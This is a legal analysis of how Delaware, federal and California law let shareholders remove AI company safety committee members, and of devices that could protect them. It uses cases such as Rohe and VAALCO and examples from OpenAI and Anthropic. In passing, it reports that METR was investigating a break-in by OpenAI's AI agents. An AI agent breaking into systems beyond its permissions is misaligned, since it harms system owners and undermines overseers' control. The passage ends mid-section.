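# Protecting Safety Committee Members at Private AI Companies from Removal by Shareholders

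## Who can remove a safety committee member, and how

A safety committee is a body inside or attached to an AI company that has authority to review, delay or stop the development or release of the company's AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both have one. Such a committee matters most when it refuses something the company's owners want, but the owners can usually respond by replacing its members. One proposed remedy is a law that would give members fixed terms and forbid removing them without a good reason. State corporate law is an obstacle, because Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, generally lets the holders of a majority of the votes remove a director at any time without giving a reason.

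These committees are still fairly rare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve AI developers and found oversight by a board-level risk committee at only three. Anthropic was one of the three but received a low mark because it had no designated committee at the time. It has since set one up.

### Shareholders, directors, officers and committees

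Shareholders put money into a company in return for shares, which usually carry a claim on its profits and a vote. They elect directors, who together form the board. Under Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board, rather than the shareholders, manages the business or directs the people who do. Those people are the officers, such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer, who handle daily operations and hire the staff. One person can hold several of these positions at once. Dario Amodei, for example, is Anthropic's chief executive, a director and one of the seven founders who together hold a majority of its general votes.

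Delaware's default is one vote per share, but a company's charter can give some shares many votes and others none, so a shareholder's voting power need not match the money they invested. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the company's founding document. It ranks below state statute and above the bylaws, which are the company's internal rules. A controlling shareholder is a person or group with enough votes to elect and remove directors without anyone else's support. Elon Musk is the controlling shareholder of SpaceX, a rocket and AI company, with more than 82% of the votes, according to AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026).

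Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes a single share, held by the founders' own company, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. That share's votes cannot elect or remove most directors, because a different class of shares gives that power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Who can remove a particular director therefore depends on which shares elected that director.

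A board committee is a small group of directors to whom the board delegates part of its power. The Delaware Code lets a committee use nearly all of the board's authority, as far as a board resolution or the bylaws allow. A board safety committee gets its power to delay a release this way, as OpenAI's did when it became a board oversight committee in 2024. An employee committee is in a weaker position because management creates it and usually makes the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

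### Five ways to lose the seat

Shareholders can remove the director from the board, which also ends the director's committee membership, since only directors can sit on a Delaware board committee. Where many people hold the shares, this takes weeks, because someone with the authority must call a special meeting, and the date that determines who may vote must fall at least ten days before it, under Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections that follow it. Unless the charter forbids it, Delaware also lets shareholders act by signed consent without a meeting, so a shareholder with most of the votes may be able to remove a director in an afternoon.

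The board can remove a director from the safety committee without removing them from the board. Directors choose who sits on their committees, and a majority of those at a meeting can change the membership, typically within days. They can act without a meeting only if every director consents, so the threatened member can insist on one and gain a little time and a chance to argue. According to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' notes, generally only shareholders can remove a director from a Delaware board. A member who loses the committee seat therefore keeps a vote on the full board, though it may count for little. A member's departure is not always bad for safety. Fortune (2025) reported that observers saw the 2024 departure of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, from its safety committee as making the committee more independent.

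When a member's term as a director is about to end, the board or its nominating committee can leave the member's name off the next list of candidates. It gives no reason, and no shareholder votes against the member. Directors serve for one year unless the company has a classified board, meaning a board divided into groups whose terms end in different years (*Roven v. Cotter*, Delaware Court of Chancery, 1988). The wait is therefore about a year at most, or up to three years with a classified board. Much depends on who draws up the list. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story from October 2026, Anthropic is using an exemption from stock exchange rules to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, and will move to three-year staggered terms only once most of the founders have gone.

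If a member's committee seat comes with a staff job, a manager can remove the member by firing them, without action by the shareholders or the board. In nearly every US state, the manager can do this the same day and for any reason the law does not forbid. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They were not committee members, but the dispute shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish the reason for a dismissal. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak says the stated problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator investigating a break-in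 by OpenAI's AI agents, and that talking to METR was part of his job.

Finally, a member can resign under pressure. A Delaware director can resign at any time by written notice, which takes effect on delivery unless it names a later date. The best-known example came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Altman. Employees revolted, investors pressed for Altman's return, and four days later Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted for the firing were leaving. An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety, so this was not a safety committee being forced out over a safety decision. It is still an awkward precedent for anyone drafting a removal law, because the directors left even though the board belonged to a nonprofit, which has no shareholders who could vote them out.

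### Three kinds of protection

A fixed term is an appointment for a stated period, such as three years. It sets when the seat is next up for appointment, but does not by itself stop anyone from removing the member early.

Under for-cause protection, a safety committee member can be removed early only on listed grounds, such as serious misconduct or incapacity, and whoever seeks the removal must show that one of them applies.

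Prohibited-reason protection is weaker. It allows removal for any reason except a forbidden one, such as a safety decision made in good faith. Unless the law provides otherwise, the member has to prove that the forbidden reason was the real one.

A hypothetical case shows the differences. It resembles a conflict that Sharma (2026) asks investors to imagine in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, in which the safety team wants more tests, the sales team wants the release, and the chief financial officer expects a shortfall for the quarter. A company has promised its customers a new model in March and has reserved the computing capacity to run it. Its safety committee, made up of three outside directors, delays the release by ninety days because testers have not finished checking whether the model helps people break into computer systems. The founder, who holds 60% of the votes,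 is furious.

If the directors have no protection, the founder can replace all three by signing a consent and, by the end of the week, have a committee willing to lift the delay.

Fixed terms with two years left to run would not change the result if the members had no other protection. The terms would prevent the founder from dropping the three from the list of nominees at the next annual meeting, but the founder can remove them today and has no need to wait.

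Under prohibited-reason protection, the founder can still remove them, and will probably say that the board needs people with more commercial experience. The three then have to prove in court that the delay was the real reason. Their evidence would be the timing of the removal and perhaps an angry email. Without such evidence, or if the founder was careful and waited two months, they may well lose. Even if they win, the model may have been on sale for a year by then.

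With for-cause protection, the founder can remove a member only on listed grounds. Disagreement over a release date is not one of them, so the three keep their seats and the delay stands. The founder can remove one of them after showing that the member took money from a competitor. If the tests come back clean and the delay has lost the company its biggest customer, the founder still cannot remove anyone, because an honest mistake is not misconduct. But if the three have only ten weeks left in their terms, the founder can wait and replace them at the annual meeting, perhaps before the delay ends.

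The case assumes that the protection is valid, but for many companies it would not be. Delaware does not let a company protect directors who stand for election every year from removal without cause, even in its charter, which is why the proposal is for a law rather than better-drafted company documents.

### The two positions

The argument for protection does not depend on many actual removals, because a member who expects to lose the seat over a long delay has a reason to ask for a short one, or to decide that the test results are good enough. Outsiders who see the committee approve releases cannot tell whether its members were satisfied or afraid. OpenAI's committee has the power to ask for delays, but its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever had to halt a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings, according to a 2025 story carried by Fortune. The pressure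 is also mostly toward release, since a delay immediately costs money that everyone in the company can see, while the harm it prevents is uncertain and would fall largely on people outside, who have no vote in the company.

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's safety oversight bodies, describes this kind of fear among their former colleagues. If conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, they write, everyone is "left guessing where the line is." Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, takes the firings as evidence against leaving AI companies to supervise themselves. The letter is limited evidence about committees, because its writers are parties to the dispute, OpenAI denies that the firings were about speaking out, and engineers who depend on a salary may be easier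 to frighten than outside directors with careers elsewhere. Still, it is a first-hand account from people whose work was AI safety, and uncertainty about the grounds for dismissal can frighten committee members as well as employees.

Shareholders argue that they bear the cost of a ninety-day delay, because lenders, suppliers and staff have a claim on the company's money before they do. They cannot order the board to release a model or overrule a committee that delays one, because the board manages the company. Their main check is choosing who sits on the board. Wolf and Solum, in *Director Removal Without Cause*, a law firm's commentary on a Delaware ruling, report that the court treated a for-cause clause as nullifying a fundamental right of stockholders. Without that right, they argue, a member who is careless, or so cautious that nothing ever ships, is accountable to nobody until the term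 ends.

The argument against protection that ought to trouble advocates of safety committees most is that it protects whoever holds the seat. If a controlling shareholder fills the committee with friends who approve everything, and those friends have for-cause protection, a more careful owner who later buys the company cannot remove them without cause.

The argument from losses is weakest where voting power is out of proportion to ownership. A founder with 60% of the votes may own a small fraction of the company, and so may bear a small fraction of the losses from a delay. The other shareholders bear the rest, but they never had the votes to remove anyone, so a law that restrains the founder takes little from them. They might even gain from it if the founder is reckless.

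Prohibited-reason protection would let shareholders dismiss a member for laziness or bad judgement and forbid only removal as punishment for an honest safety decision. This compromise is hard to enforce when one person can remove a member without explanation, because that leaves very little evidence of the reason. The founder in the invented example exploited this weakness.

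## Delaware's rules on removing directors

The founder in the invented example can replace three directors with a signature because of Section 141(k) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, the statute that governs companies incorporated in the state. Section 141(k), in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, lets shareholders remove directors, with two exceptions. The statute did not mention removal until 1967, although Delaware courts had long accepted that shareholders could remove a director for cause. The legislature added Section 141(k) in 1974, allowing removal without cause as well, and judges have since refused to let company documents weaken it.

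### The rule and its two exceptions

The rule lets shareholders remove any director, or the whole board at once, "with or without cause," so a director who chairs a safety committee is as exposed as any other. Removal requires a majority of all the shares entitled to vote in an election of directors, not just of the shares represented at the meeting. In a company with 100 million voting shares, it takes more than 50 million votes, even if the holders of 30 million do not vote. Replacing a director at the annual meeting is easier, because under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* the candidates with the most votes normally win, however few people vote. Scattered shareholders may therefore prefer to wait for the annual meeting, but a founder with 60% of the votes can remove or replace a director alone.

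The most important exception is for classified boards, which under section 141(d) can have up to three classes. Shareholders can remove a director of such a board only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. This protection applies by default, so the company does not have to write it into its documents.

The statute does not define cause or set a procedure for establishing it. *Rohe v. Reliance Training Network, Inc.* (Strine, 2000), a decision of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for corporate disputes, lists examples of cause from a legal treatise, including malfeasance, gross misconduct or neglect, fraud in obtaining the seat, taking company funds, incompetence, gross inefficiency and moral turpitude. Most of these are very different from an honest decision to delay a model, but a determined founder could still try to call an expensive delay incompetence or gross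 inefficiency.

The other exception is for companies whose charters provide for cumulative voting. Each share carries as many votes as there are seats to fill, and its holder can put all of them on one candidate. Suppose a board has seven seats and the company has 100 shares. A group with 13 shares can put 91 votes on one candidate. The other 87 shares carry 609 votes, which is not enough to give seven rivals more than 91 each, so the group is sure of a seat. Under section 141(k), shareholders cannot remove a director without cause if the votes against removal would be enough to elect that director under cumulative voting. The group's 13 shares would therefore protect one director from removal without cause by a founder with 60 shares.

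The exception applies only when shareholders remove less than the entire board. The founder can avoid it by removing all seven directors together, but the minority could vote its own candidate back in at the next election.

### Directors elected by one class of shares

When one class of shares elects particular directors, as at Anthropic, the last sentence of section 141(k) lets only the holders of that class vote on removing them without cause. If an outside trust holds the class that elects the safety committee's members, the founder cannot remove them without cause, despite holding 60% of the ordinary votes. The trust can do so at any time.

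Strine held in *Rohe*, however, that a shareholder who can vote for even one director can join a vote to remove any of the others for cause. The class sentence mentions only removal "without cause," and those words would be redundant if the class also controlled removals for cause. Strine suggested that the rule may exist because no shareholder should have to put up with a director guilty of serious wrongdoing. A founder could therefore use all of those votes to remove a member elected by the trust, as long as the cause was real.

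### Clauses that the courts struck down

*Rohe* concerned a small Pittsburgh company that broadcast educational seminars. Christine Rohe and Constance Rohe Saxman controlled nearly 75% of its shares until an investor, Gilat Communications, bought about 30% of the company for $4 million. The new charter named seven directors, including both women. In 2000 their fellow directors accused them of charging personal expenses to company credit cards and giving improper raises, and called a shareholders' meeting to remove them for cause. Gilat and a third founder outvoted them. The two women argued that the charter guaranteed their seats until January 2002, when Gilat's investment period ended.

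Strine ruled against the two women. A Delaware charter can name directors only for an initial period, after which they must all stand for election every year unless the board is classified. A charter or bylaw also cannot take away stockholders' power to remove directors, which the opinion calls "a fundamental element of stockholder authority." Naming the members of a safety committee in the charter would therefore not give them lasting seats. These limits were Delaware's choice, and other states could choose differently. The company had been incorporated in Texas until 1999, when it moved to Delaware with the two women's support. Texas law at the time let shareholders decide by unanimous agreement who the directors were, how long they served and how they could lose their seats.

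The second case concerned a clause much closer to what advocates of safety committees want. VAALCO Energy, a Houston oil company, had a classified board, and its charter and bylaws allowed removal only for cause. Under pressure from large investors, it switched to annual elections in 2010 but left the removal clause in place, as other companies' lawyers commonly did. Reder and Meyers report in *Delaware Court Invalidates Commonly-Used Corporate Classified Board Provision* that by September 2015 the shares had lost nearly 80% of their value in a year, and a group holding about 11% of them set out to replace four of the seven directors. The company responded that the group could not remove directors without cause.

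Ruling orally straight after argument in *In re VAALCO Energy, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, Laster (2015) declared the clause invalid in both documents because VAALCO's board fitted neither of the two exceptions in section 141(k). The company's best argument rested on section 141(d), which allows a board to have "1, 2 or 3 classes." If one class is enough, a board elected all at once might count as classified. Laster thought a single-class classified board "somewhat oxymoronic" and found another explanation for the wording in a 1974 commentary. The drafters had apparently wanted to make clear that directors elected by a special class of shares did not form an extra class of the board. VAALCO had also told its shareholders that it was ending the classified board, not reducing it to one class.

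The company also pointed to about 175 other public companies with similar clauses. Laster replied that these "wacky provisions" came from people not reading the statute. VAALCO settled two days later, two of its directors resigned, and plaintiffs' lawyers began sending demand letters to the other companies and sued several, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Vaalco Energy, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2016).

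Laster rejected for-cause protection for directors who stand for election every year because the legislature had not allowed it, and he found nothing wrong with it in principle. That is fairly good news for someone drafting a safety committee law, since a legislature can amend a statute more easily than it can answer a ruling that such protection violates a deeper principle of corporate law.

Nutrisystem, a weight-loss company, was among the 175. In January 2016 its board deleted the for-cause requirement from the bylaws but kept a rule that removal needed two-thirds of the voting power, and a shareholder sued. The directors argued that because a majority "may" remove directors under section 141(k), the bylaws could require a larger vote. Glasscock (2017), in *Frechter v. Zier*, called this an unnatural reading. A majority may choose whether to use its power, but a bylaw that stops a majority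 from using it contradicts the statute. Glasscock found Laster's ruling instructive but noted that oral rulings are not part of the court's case law, so the written opinions in *Rohe* and *Frechter* carry more weight.

### Whether a charter can require a two-thirds vote

Glasscock ruled only on a bylaw and noted in a footnote that he had not considered any charter provision. In another footnote, he contrasted the rule on bylaws with section 102(b)(4), in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter I. Formation*, which lets a charter require a larger vote than the statute does for "any corporate action."

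Practising lawyers have mostly read this as leaving room for a two-thirds rule in the charter. Zeberkiewicz and Norman argue in their article *Frechter v. Zier* (2017) that because section 102(b)(4) mentions charters, it permits the higher vote there and rules it out in bylaws. K&L Gates' *Chancery Court Decision, Invalidating Supermajority Director Removal Bylaw, Has Broad Implications* (2017) advises companies that such a rule must be in the charter to be valid. Wolf and Solum, writing before *Frechter*, thought only that a court might uphold a charter rule. They also saw a policy reason to uphold it, since a high vote makes removal harder, whereas VAALCO's clause had taken away the right to remove directors without cause.

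A charter rule requiring a two-thirds vote to remove directors is probably valid, but the point is not settled. There is a decent argument against it, because it stops a simple majority just as effectively as a two-thirds bylaw, and Glasscock objected to the bylaw for that reason. Section 102(b)(1) also forbids charter terms that are contrary to Delaware law, and Laster struck out VAALCO's for-cause clause from the charter as well as the bylaws. But section 102(b)(4) expressly permits a charter to require a larger vote than the statute does, and neither a for-cause clause nor a two-thirds bylaw had similar statutory permission.

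Even a valid rule would do little against concentrated control. Elon Musk, with more than 82% of SpaceX's votes, could satisfy it alone. The founder with 60% would need support from holders of nearly 7% more of the votes, or could wait and replace the director at the next annual election, which the rule doesn't cover.

Putting the higher voting requirement in the charter would at least protect it from easy repeal. Zeberkiewicz and Norman recount *Frankino v. Gleason* (1999), in which a shareholder with 55% of the votes wanted to enlarge the board and fill the new seats. One bylaw set the number of directors, and a second required an 80% vote to change the first. The 80% requirement did not cover the second bylaw itself, so the shareholder repealed that bylaw by simple majority and then enlarged the board. The court upheld both steps. This approach would fail against a charter clause, because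 section 242(b)(4) allows shareholders to repeal a higher voting requirement in the charter only by that same higher vote.

A court can reject a clause as unfair even if it satisfies the statute. In *Chesapeake v. Shore* (2000), the court struck down a higher voting requirement that a board had adopted during a takeover fight, mainly to make itself harder to remove. A company that wants to protect its safety committee this way would do better to adopt the requirement before any dispute starts.

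### What the statute leaves open

A classified board is the simplest lawful way to get for-cause protection, but investors dislike it. According to *Doubling Down on “Plain Language”* (Reder and Onyeador, 2017), the share of S&P 500 companies with one fell from 32.1% in 2011 to 10.9% in 2015. If a company abolishes its classified board, directors can lose the protection partway through their terms. In *Roven v. Cotter*, the Delaware Court of Chancery approved a plan to abolish a classified board and then remove a director without cause. Directors have some defence if the charter establishes the classified board, because shareholders need the board's approval to amend the charter but can change bylaws on their own.

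A special class of shares gives a company more freedom. Under section 141(d), the charter can give the directors elected by that class longer terms and more votes than other directors. The extra votes also count in committees unless the company provides otherwise. A company could issue one share to a safety trust, let the trust elect three directors for five-year terms, and give those three the deciding votes on the safety committee. The founder could not then remove the three without cause, but their independence would depend on the trust's. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation holds special shares of this general kind.

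A controlling shareholder can also promise by contract to vote for particular members. Strine noted that an agreement can bind shareholders in ways that a charter cannot. But Delaware judges will not infer such a promise from vague wording. The two women in *Rohe* lost partly because no document expressly committed Gilat to vote for them. Even a clear promise may not cover removal for cause. Strine cited New York courts, which treat faithful service as an implied condition of such promises. The larger difficulty is that the founder must be willing to sign.

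Section 141(a) lets a charter give some of the board's powers to other people. A charter could give an outside panel the power to block a model's release, and set the panel members' terms and the grounds for dismissing them. Section 141(k) applies only to directors, so it gives shareholders no right to remove panel members. Section 102(b)(7) allows a charter to limit panel members' personal liability as it can a director's. Under section 102(d), a charter provision can also depend on a decision by an outside person or body, so a clause could bar release until a named testing organisation approves the model.

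None of the three removal cases tested an arrangement like this. A court might treat a panel with too much power as a board and apply the rules for directors to it. The board and shareholders could also amend the charter to abolish the panel, unless the charter required a larger vote for that.

Section 141(c), which covers board committees, gives their members neither a fixed term nor protection from losing the seat. A committee cannot add these protections itself, because the statute forbids committees to adopt or amend bylaws. However, the VAALCO ruling was about section 141(k), which concerns removal from the board, so it does not directly prevent a charter from protecting a committee seat. Facebook's charter has a clause that protects members of its privacy committee. Such a clause would not stop shareholders from removing a member from the board.

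A board cannot remove a director itself. In *Rohe*, Strine rejected the idea that a bylaw could let directors declare a colleague's seat vacant instead of leaving removal to shareholders. Abolishing a director's seat does not work either. In 2010 the Court of Chancery struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk a board, Mondaq reports.

### Removal by written consent and by a court

Section 228 lets the founder act in an afternoon by signing a consent, on paper or electronically, without giving notice beforehand. The company must promptly tell the other shareholders afterwards. Where many holders must sign, the company has to receive enough consents within 60 days of the first. A holder can also sign a consent that takes effect up to 60 days later, either at a set time or when a particular event happens. A founder could therefore sign a removal that takes effect if the committee has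 not approved a release by a certain date.

A charter can help protect a safety committee by forbidding written consents, which forces shareholders to vote at a meeting. Only the board, or someone whom the charter or bylaws authorise, can call a special meeting. A founder without that authority must wait for the annual meeting if the board refuses to call one, and the Court of Chancery can order a company to hold its annual meeting once 13 months have passed since the last one. For directors who stand for election every year, this could delay removal by most of a year, even without a for-cause clause. The protection depends on the rest of the board, though, since a board that sides with the founder can call a meeting on ten days' notice.

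Under section 225, a director or shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to decide whether a removal was valid. The court can also examine a resignation, which might help a member who quit under improper pressure. The two women in *Rohe* used this section. Strine refused to stop the shareholders' meeting but ordered the board to give the women notice of any action that would have needed one of their votes. The ruling on their removal came on 21 July 2000, eleven weeks after the vote. That is quick for a lawsuit, but a replacement committee could have released a model well before then. The section covers only directors and officers, so an employee who loses a place on an internal committee cannot use it, and a director who loses only a committee seat probably cannot either.

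Section 225 also allows the Court of Chancery to remove a director, but on much narrower grounds than shareholders need. A court must first have convicted the director of a felony connected with the job or found that the director breached the duty of loyalty. The Court of Chancery must then find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm to the company. A member who delays a release in good faith is therefore unlikely to be removed this way.

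### Amendments up to 2026

Delaware revises its corporation law almost every year, but the official text of section 141 shows no amendment since 2020. In 2025 the legislature rewrote the rules on controlling shareholders' dealings with their companies but did not change the rules on removal. McCarter & English's *Recent Amendments to the General Corporation Law of the State of Delaware* describes a second set of amendments that year, which dealt mainly with matters such as registered offices, merger filings and franchise taxes. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 353* (2026), in force since 1 August 2026, changed only sections 242, 275 and 312, which concern charter amendments, dissolution and revival. The state constitution requires two-thirds of the members of each house to approve any change to the corporation law. Technical updates routinely get that majority, but a bill that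 took power away from controlling shareholders would be much harder to pass.

The table sets out how each device stands under the law as of 2026.

| Device | Valid today? | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Naming members in the charter for a fixed period, with annual elections | No, beyond an initial period | Removal at any time, or replacement at the annual meeting |
| For-cause clause, with annual elections | No, unless the company has cumulative voting, and then only within its limits | Removal without cause |
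| Classified board | Yes, and for-cause protection is the default | Loss of the committee seat, replacement when the term ends, or abolition of the classes |
| Cumulative voting | Yes, if the charter adopts it | Removal of the whole board at once, or removal where too few shareholders support the member |
| Two-thirds removal vote in the bylaws | No | Removal by a simple majority |
| Two-thirds removal vote in the charter | Probably, but no court has settled it in these cases | Removal by a holder of two-thirds of the votes, or replacement at the annual meeting |
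| Special class of shares that elects the members | Yes | Removal by the holder of that class, or removal for cause by all voting shareholders |
| Contract to vote for named members | Yes, if the wording is clear | Votes by shareholders who did not sign, and perhaps removal for cause |
| Charter ban on written consents | Yes | Removal at a meeting |
| Charter powers for people who are not directors | The statute allows it, but the removal cases did not test it | A charter amendment that abolishes the body |
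| Charter protection for a committee seat | The statute neither grants nor clearly forbids it | Removal from the board, which also ends the committee seat |

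## Which lawmakers can override shareholders' removal rights

A company can protect its safety committee only as far as section 141(k) allows, and a controlling shareholder has little reason to allow even that much protection. Congress, the Delaware legislature, the legislature of another state such as California, or a government lawyer negotiating with a single company could provide more. These authorities differ mainly in how many companies they can reach and how easily a company can avoid their requirements.

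### Congress

Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and Congress may regulate commerce among the states, which includes selling AI models across the country. If Congress allowed the early removal of safety committee members only for cause, that rule would override Delaware's section 141(k). The founder could not avoid it by reincorporating the company in Texas, because the federal rule would apply there too. Corporate law is mostly state law only because Congress has left it to the states, and Congress has taken over parts of it several times.

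The Investment Company Act of 1940 regulates mutual funds, whose managers usually set up the fund and then charge it fees. The Act requires at least 40% of a fund's directors to be independent of those managers, and the independent directors must approve each renewal of the managers' contract and choose the auditor. For certain trusts older than the Act, it also lets holders of two-thirds of the shares remove a trustee. That rule gives shareholders a power instead of limiting one, but it is a precedent for using a federal statute to decide who can remove the people overseeing a business.

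Congress regulated boards more closely in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. With few exceptions, a company listed on a US stock exchange must have an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors. That committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor, and can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense. The exchanges exempt companies with a controlling shareholder from several other independence rules, but not from the audit committee rule. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve also requires large bank holding companies to have a risk committee, which is perhaps the closest existing counterpart to an AI safety committee.

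None of these laws protects independent directors from removal. A founder with 60% of the votes can remove a Delaware company's entire audit committee, as long as the replacements are also independent. A federal rule allowing removal only for cause would therefore be new, though it would rest on the same power over commerce as the older laws.

Congress would need to put the removal rule in the statute itself because of a dispute from the 1980s, when companies began issuing shares with ten votes each. Holders usually had to convert these shares to ordinary ones before selling them, so over the years the votes became concentrated among managers who did not sell. The New York Stock Exchange had a rule against unequal voting but stopped enforcing it and then proposed to relax it. In July 1988 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded with Rule 19c-4, which barred exchanges from listing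 a company that cut its existing shareholders' voting rights, even if the shareholders had approved the cut.

The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the rule in *The Business Roundtable, Petitioner, v. Securities and Exchange Commission, Respondent* (1990). The SEC had relied on its general power to change exchange rules to further the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The court held that the Act's provisions on shareholder voting covered disclosure and procedure, not how much voting power each shareholder has. Otherwise, it reasoned, the SEC could create its own federal corporate law by controlling which companies had access to the stock market.

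A rule on who can remove safety committee members would divide power between shareholders and directors in much the same way, so an AI agency with only a general mandate to promote safety would probably lose the same argument. *SEC Authority over Shareholder Voting Rights*, a paper by a UCLA law professor, explains that an agency can fill gaps in a statute and that its rules then prevail over conflicting state law. But a statute must give the agency authority over the subject. Sarbanes-Oxley used the same method that failed in 1990, a condition on stock exchange listing, and it worked because Congress had written the condition itself.

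Even an agency rule that Congress has expressly authorised may not survive a legal challenge. In 2010 Congress authorised the SEC to let shareholders put their own candidates on the company's ballot papers, and the SEC adopted a rule to do so. The same court struck it down in *Business Roundtable, et al. v. SEC* (2011) because the SEC had not adequately considered the rule's effect on efficiency, competition and capital formation. Opponents cannot challenge a statute on that ground. A sensible bill would therefore set the members' terms and the for-cause rule in its own text, and leave an agency to decide only details that change quickly, such as which models count as frontier (most capable) models.

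The bill would also have to cover every kind of removal it is meant to prevent. In *Burks v. Lasker* (1979), a case about mutual fund directors, the US Supreme Court held that state law fills the gaps in a federal scheme unless it conflicts with federal policy. If the bill protected a member's seat on the safety committee but did not mention the board, the founder would argue that section 141(k) still allowed removal from the board, which would end the committee seat as well. A judge might reject that argument as defeating the law's purpose, but a sentence protecting the board seat too would remove the doubt.

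### Delaware

Delaware's legislature could get a similar result with a much shorter law by adding a third exception to section 141(k), for directors who sit on a safety committee with stated powers. VAALCO's clause failed only because the statute had no such exception for it, so the courts should readily accept the change. The amendment would apply to new companies and to existing ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. It would not apply to SpaceX, which moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024.

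An optional exception would let a company adopt for-cause protection in its charter. This might help founders who are willing to limit their own power in order to reassure customers or staff, but it would not constrain a founder who wants to stay in control. A mandatory exception would bind that founder, who could then reincorporate the company in another state.

A company can leave Delaware fairly easily. The board approves a conversion, the holders of a majority of the shares vote for it, and the company files the papers. The new state's rules on removal then apply. Tesla's shareholders voted in June 2024 to move the company to Texas, a few months after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court reviewed TripAdvisor's planned move to Nevada under its most lenient standard, although shareholders complained that the move would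 shield the company's controller from lawsuits.

Delaware could make it harder for companies to leave by requiring the safety committee's consent to any conversion. That could keep companies already incorporated there, but founders of new AI companies would incorporate elsewhere. Fees and taxes from incorporation also supply a large part of the state's revenue, so legislators have a reason not to drive founders away.

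### California and the internal affairs doctrine

California has a more direct interest than Delaware, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. The main obstacle to a California law is the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs relations among its shareholders, directors and officers. The doctrine protects companies from conflicting requirements. If California required three-year terms for a director and New York required annual elections, a company operating in both states could not obey both.

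California has claimed an exception for decades. Section 2115 of its Corporations Code applies parts of California law to a company incorporated elsewhere if more than half of its business, measured by property, payroll and sales, is in California and Californians hold more than half of its voting shares. Lawyers call these quasi-California corporations. The parts that apply include California's rule on removing directors without cause, so California claims authority over the same subject that a safety committee law would govern.

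The leading case on section 2115 is the Delaware Supreme Court's *VantagePoint Venture Partners 1996 v. Examen, Inc* (2005). Examen, a Delaware company, planned to merge with a subsidiary of the publisher Reed Elsevier. VantagePoint, an investment fund that held most of Examen's preferred shares, opposed the merger. Under Delaware law the preferred and ordinary shares voted together, so the merger would pass. California law would have given the preferred shares a separate vote, which would have let VantagePoint block it. Examen sued in Delaware on 3 March 2005 for a ruling that Delaware law applied, and VantagePoint sued in California five days later.

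The Delaware courts acted first and ruled for Examen. The state's Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally requires only one state's law to govern a company's internal affairs, so the internal affairs doctrine is more than a custom among courts.

A Delaware ruling does not bind California's courts. In 1982 a California appeals court applied section 2115 to make a Utah company use cumulative voting. Kirkland & Ellis' *Delaware Supreme Court Holds California Corporate Long-Arm Statute Violates Internal Affairs Doctrine* (2005) advised clients that *VantagePoint* had not completely settled whether section 2115 applied to private companies. *Trap for the Unwary* (2005), another lawyers' note, warned that companies might not be able to tell which state's law applied to them. The answer may depend on which court rules first, so a company that wanted Delaware law would sue in Delaware.

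Section 2115 would be a weak basis for a safety committee law even if it were valid. It exempts companies listed on the main US stock exchanges, so it would not cover Anthropic once its shares traded on one. A company's coverage can also change as the proportion of its sales or shareholders in California changes. The California removal rule that the section applies also lets shareholders remove directors without cause, so the legislature would have to change that rule too.

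California tried a broader approach in 2018, when it required public companies headquartered in the state to have women on their boards, even if they were incorporated elsewhere. A state judge struck the law down in 2022 for violating equal protection, so the case did not settle whether California could regulate the boards of Delaware companies in this way.

*Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), a California appeals decision, is more encouraging for supporters of a state law. Alexander Lidow, the chief executive of a Delaware company, alleged that the board had forced him out for raising concerns about possible wrongdoing. The company argued that Delaware law governed the choice of its officers. The court agreed that Delaware law usually would, but held that removing an officer in retaliation for reporting illegal conduct affected the public, and so applied California law. This gives a state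 law that bans removal for certain reasons a better chance of applying to companies incorporated elsewhere than one that allows removal only for cause. But Lidow was an officer, and a court might be less willing to interfere with shareholders' votes on a director.

### A settlement with one company

Government lawyers with legal leverage over a company can negotiate terms that no legislature has enacted. OpenAI's safety committee got part of its current authority this way. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because a nonprofit controlled the business and held charitable assets.

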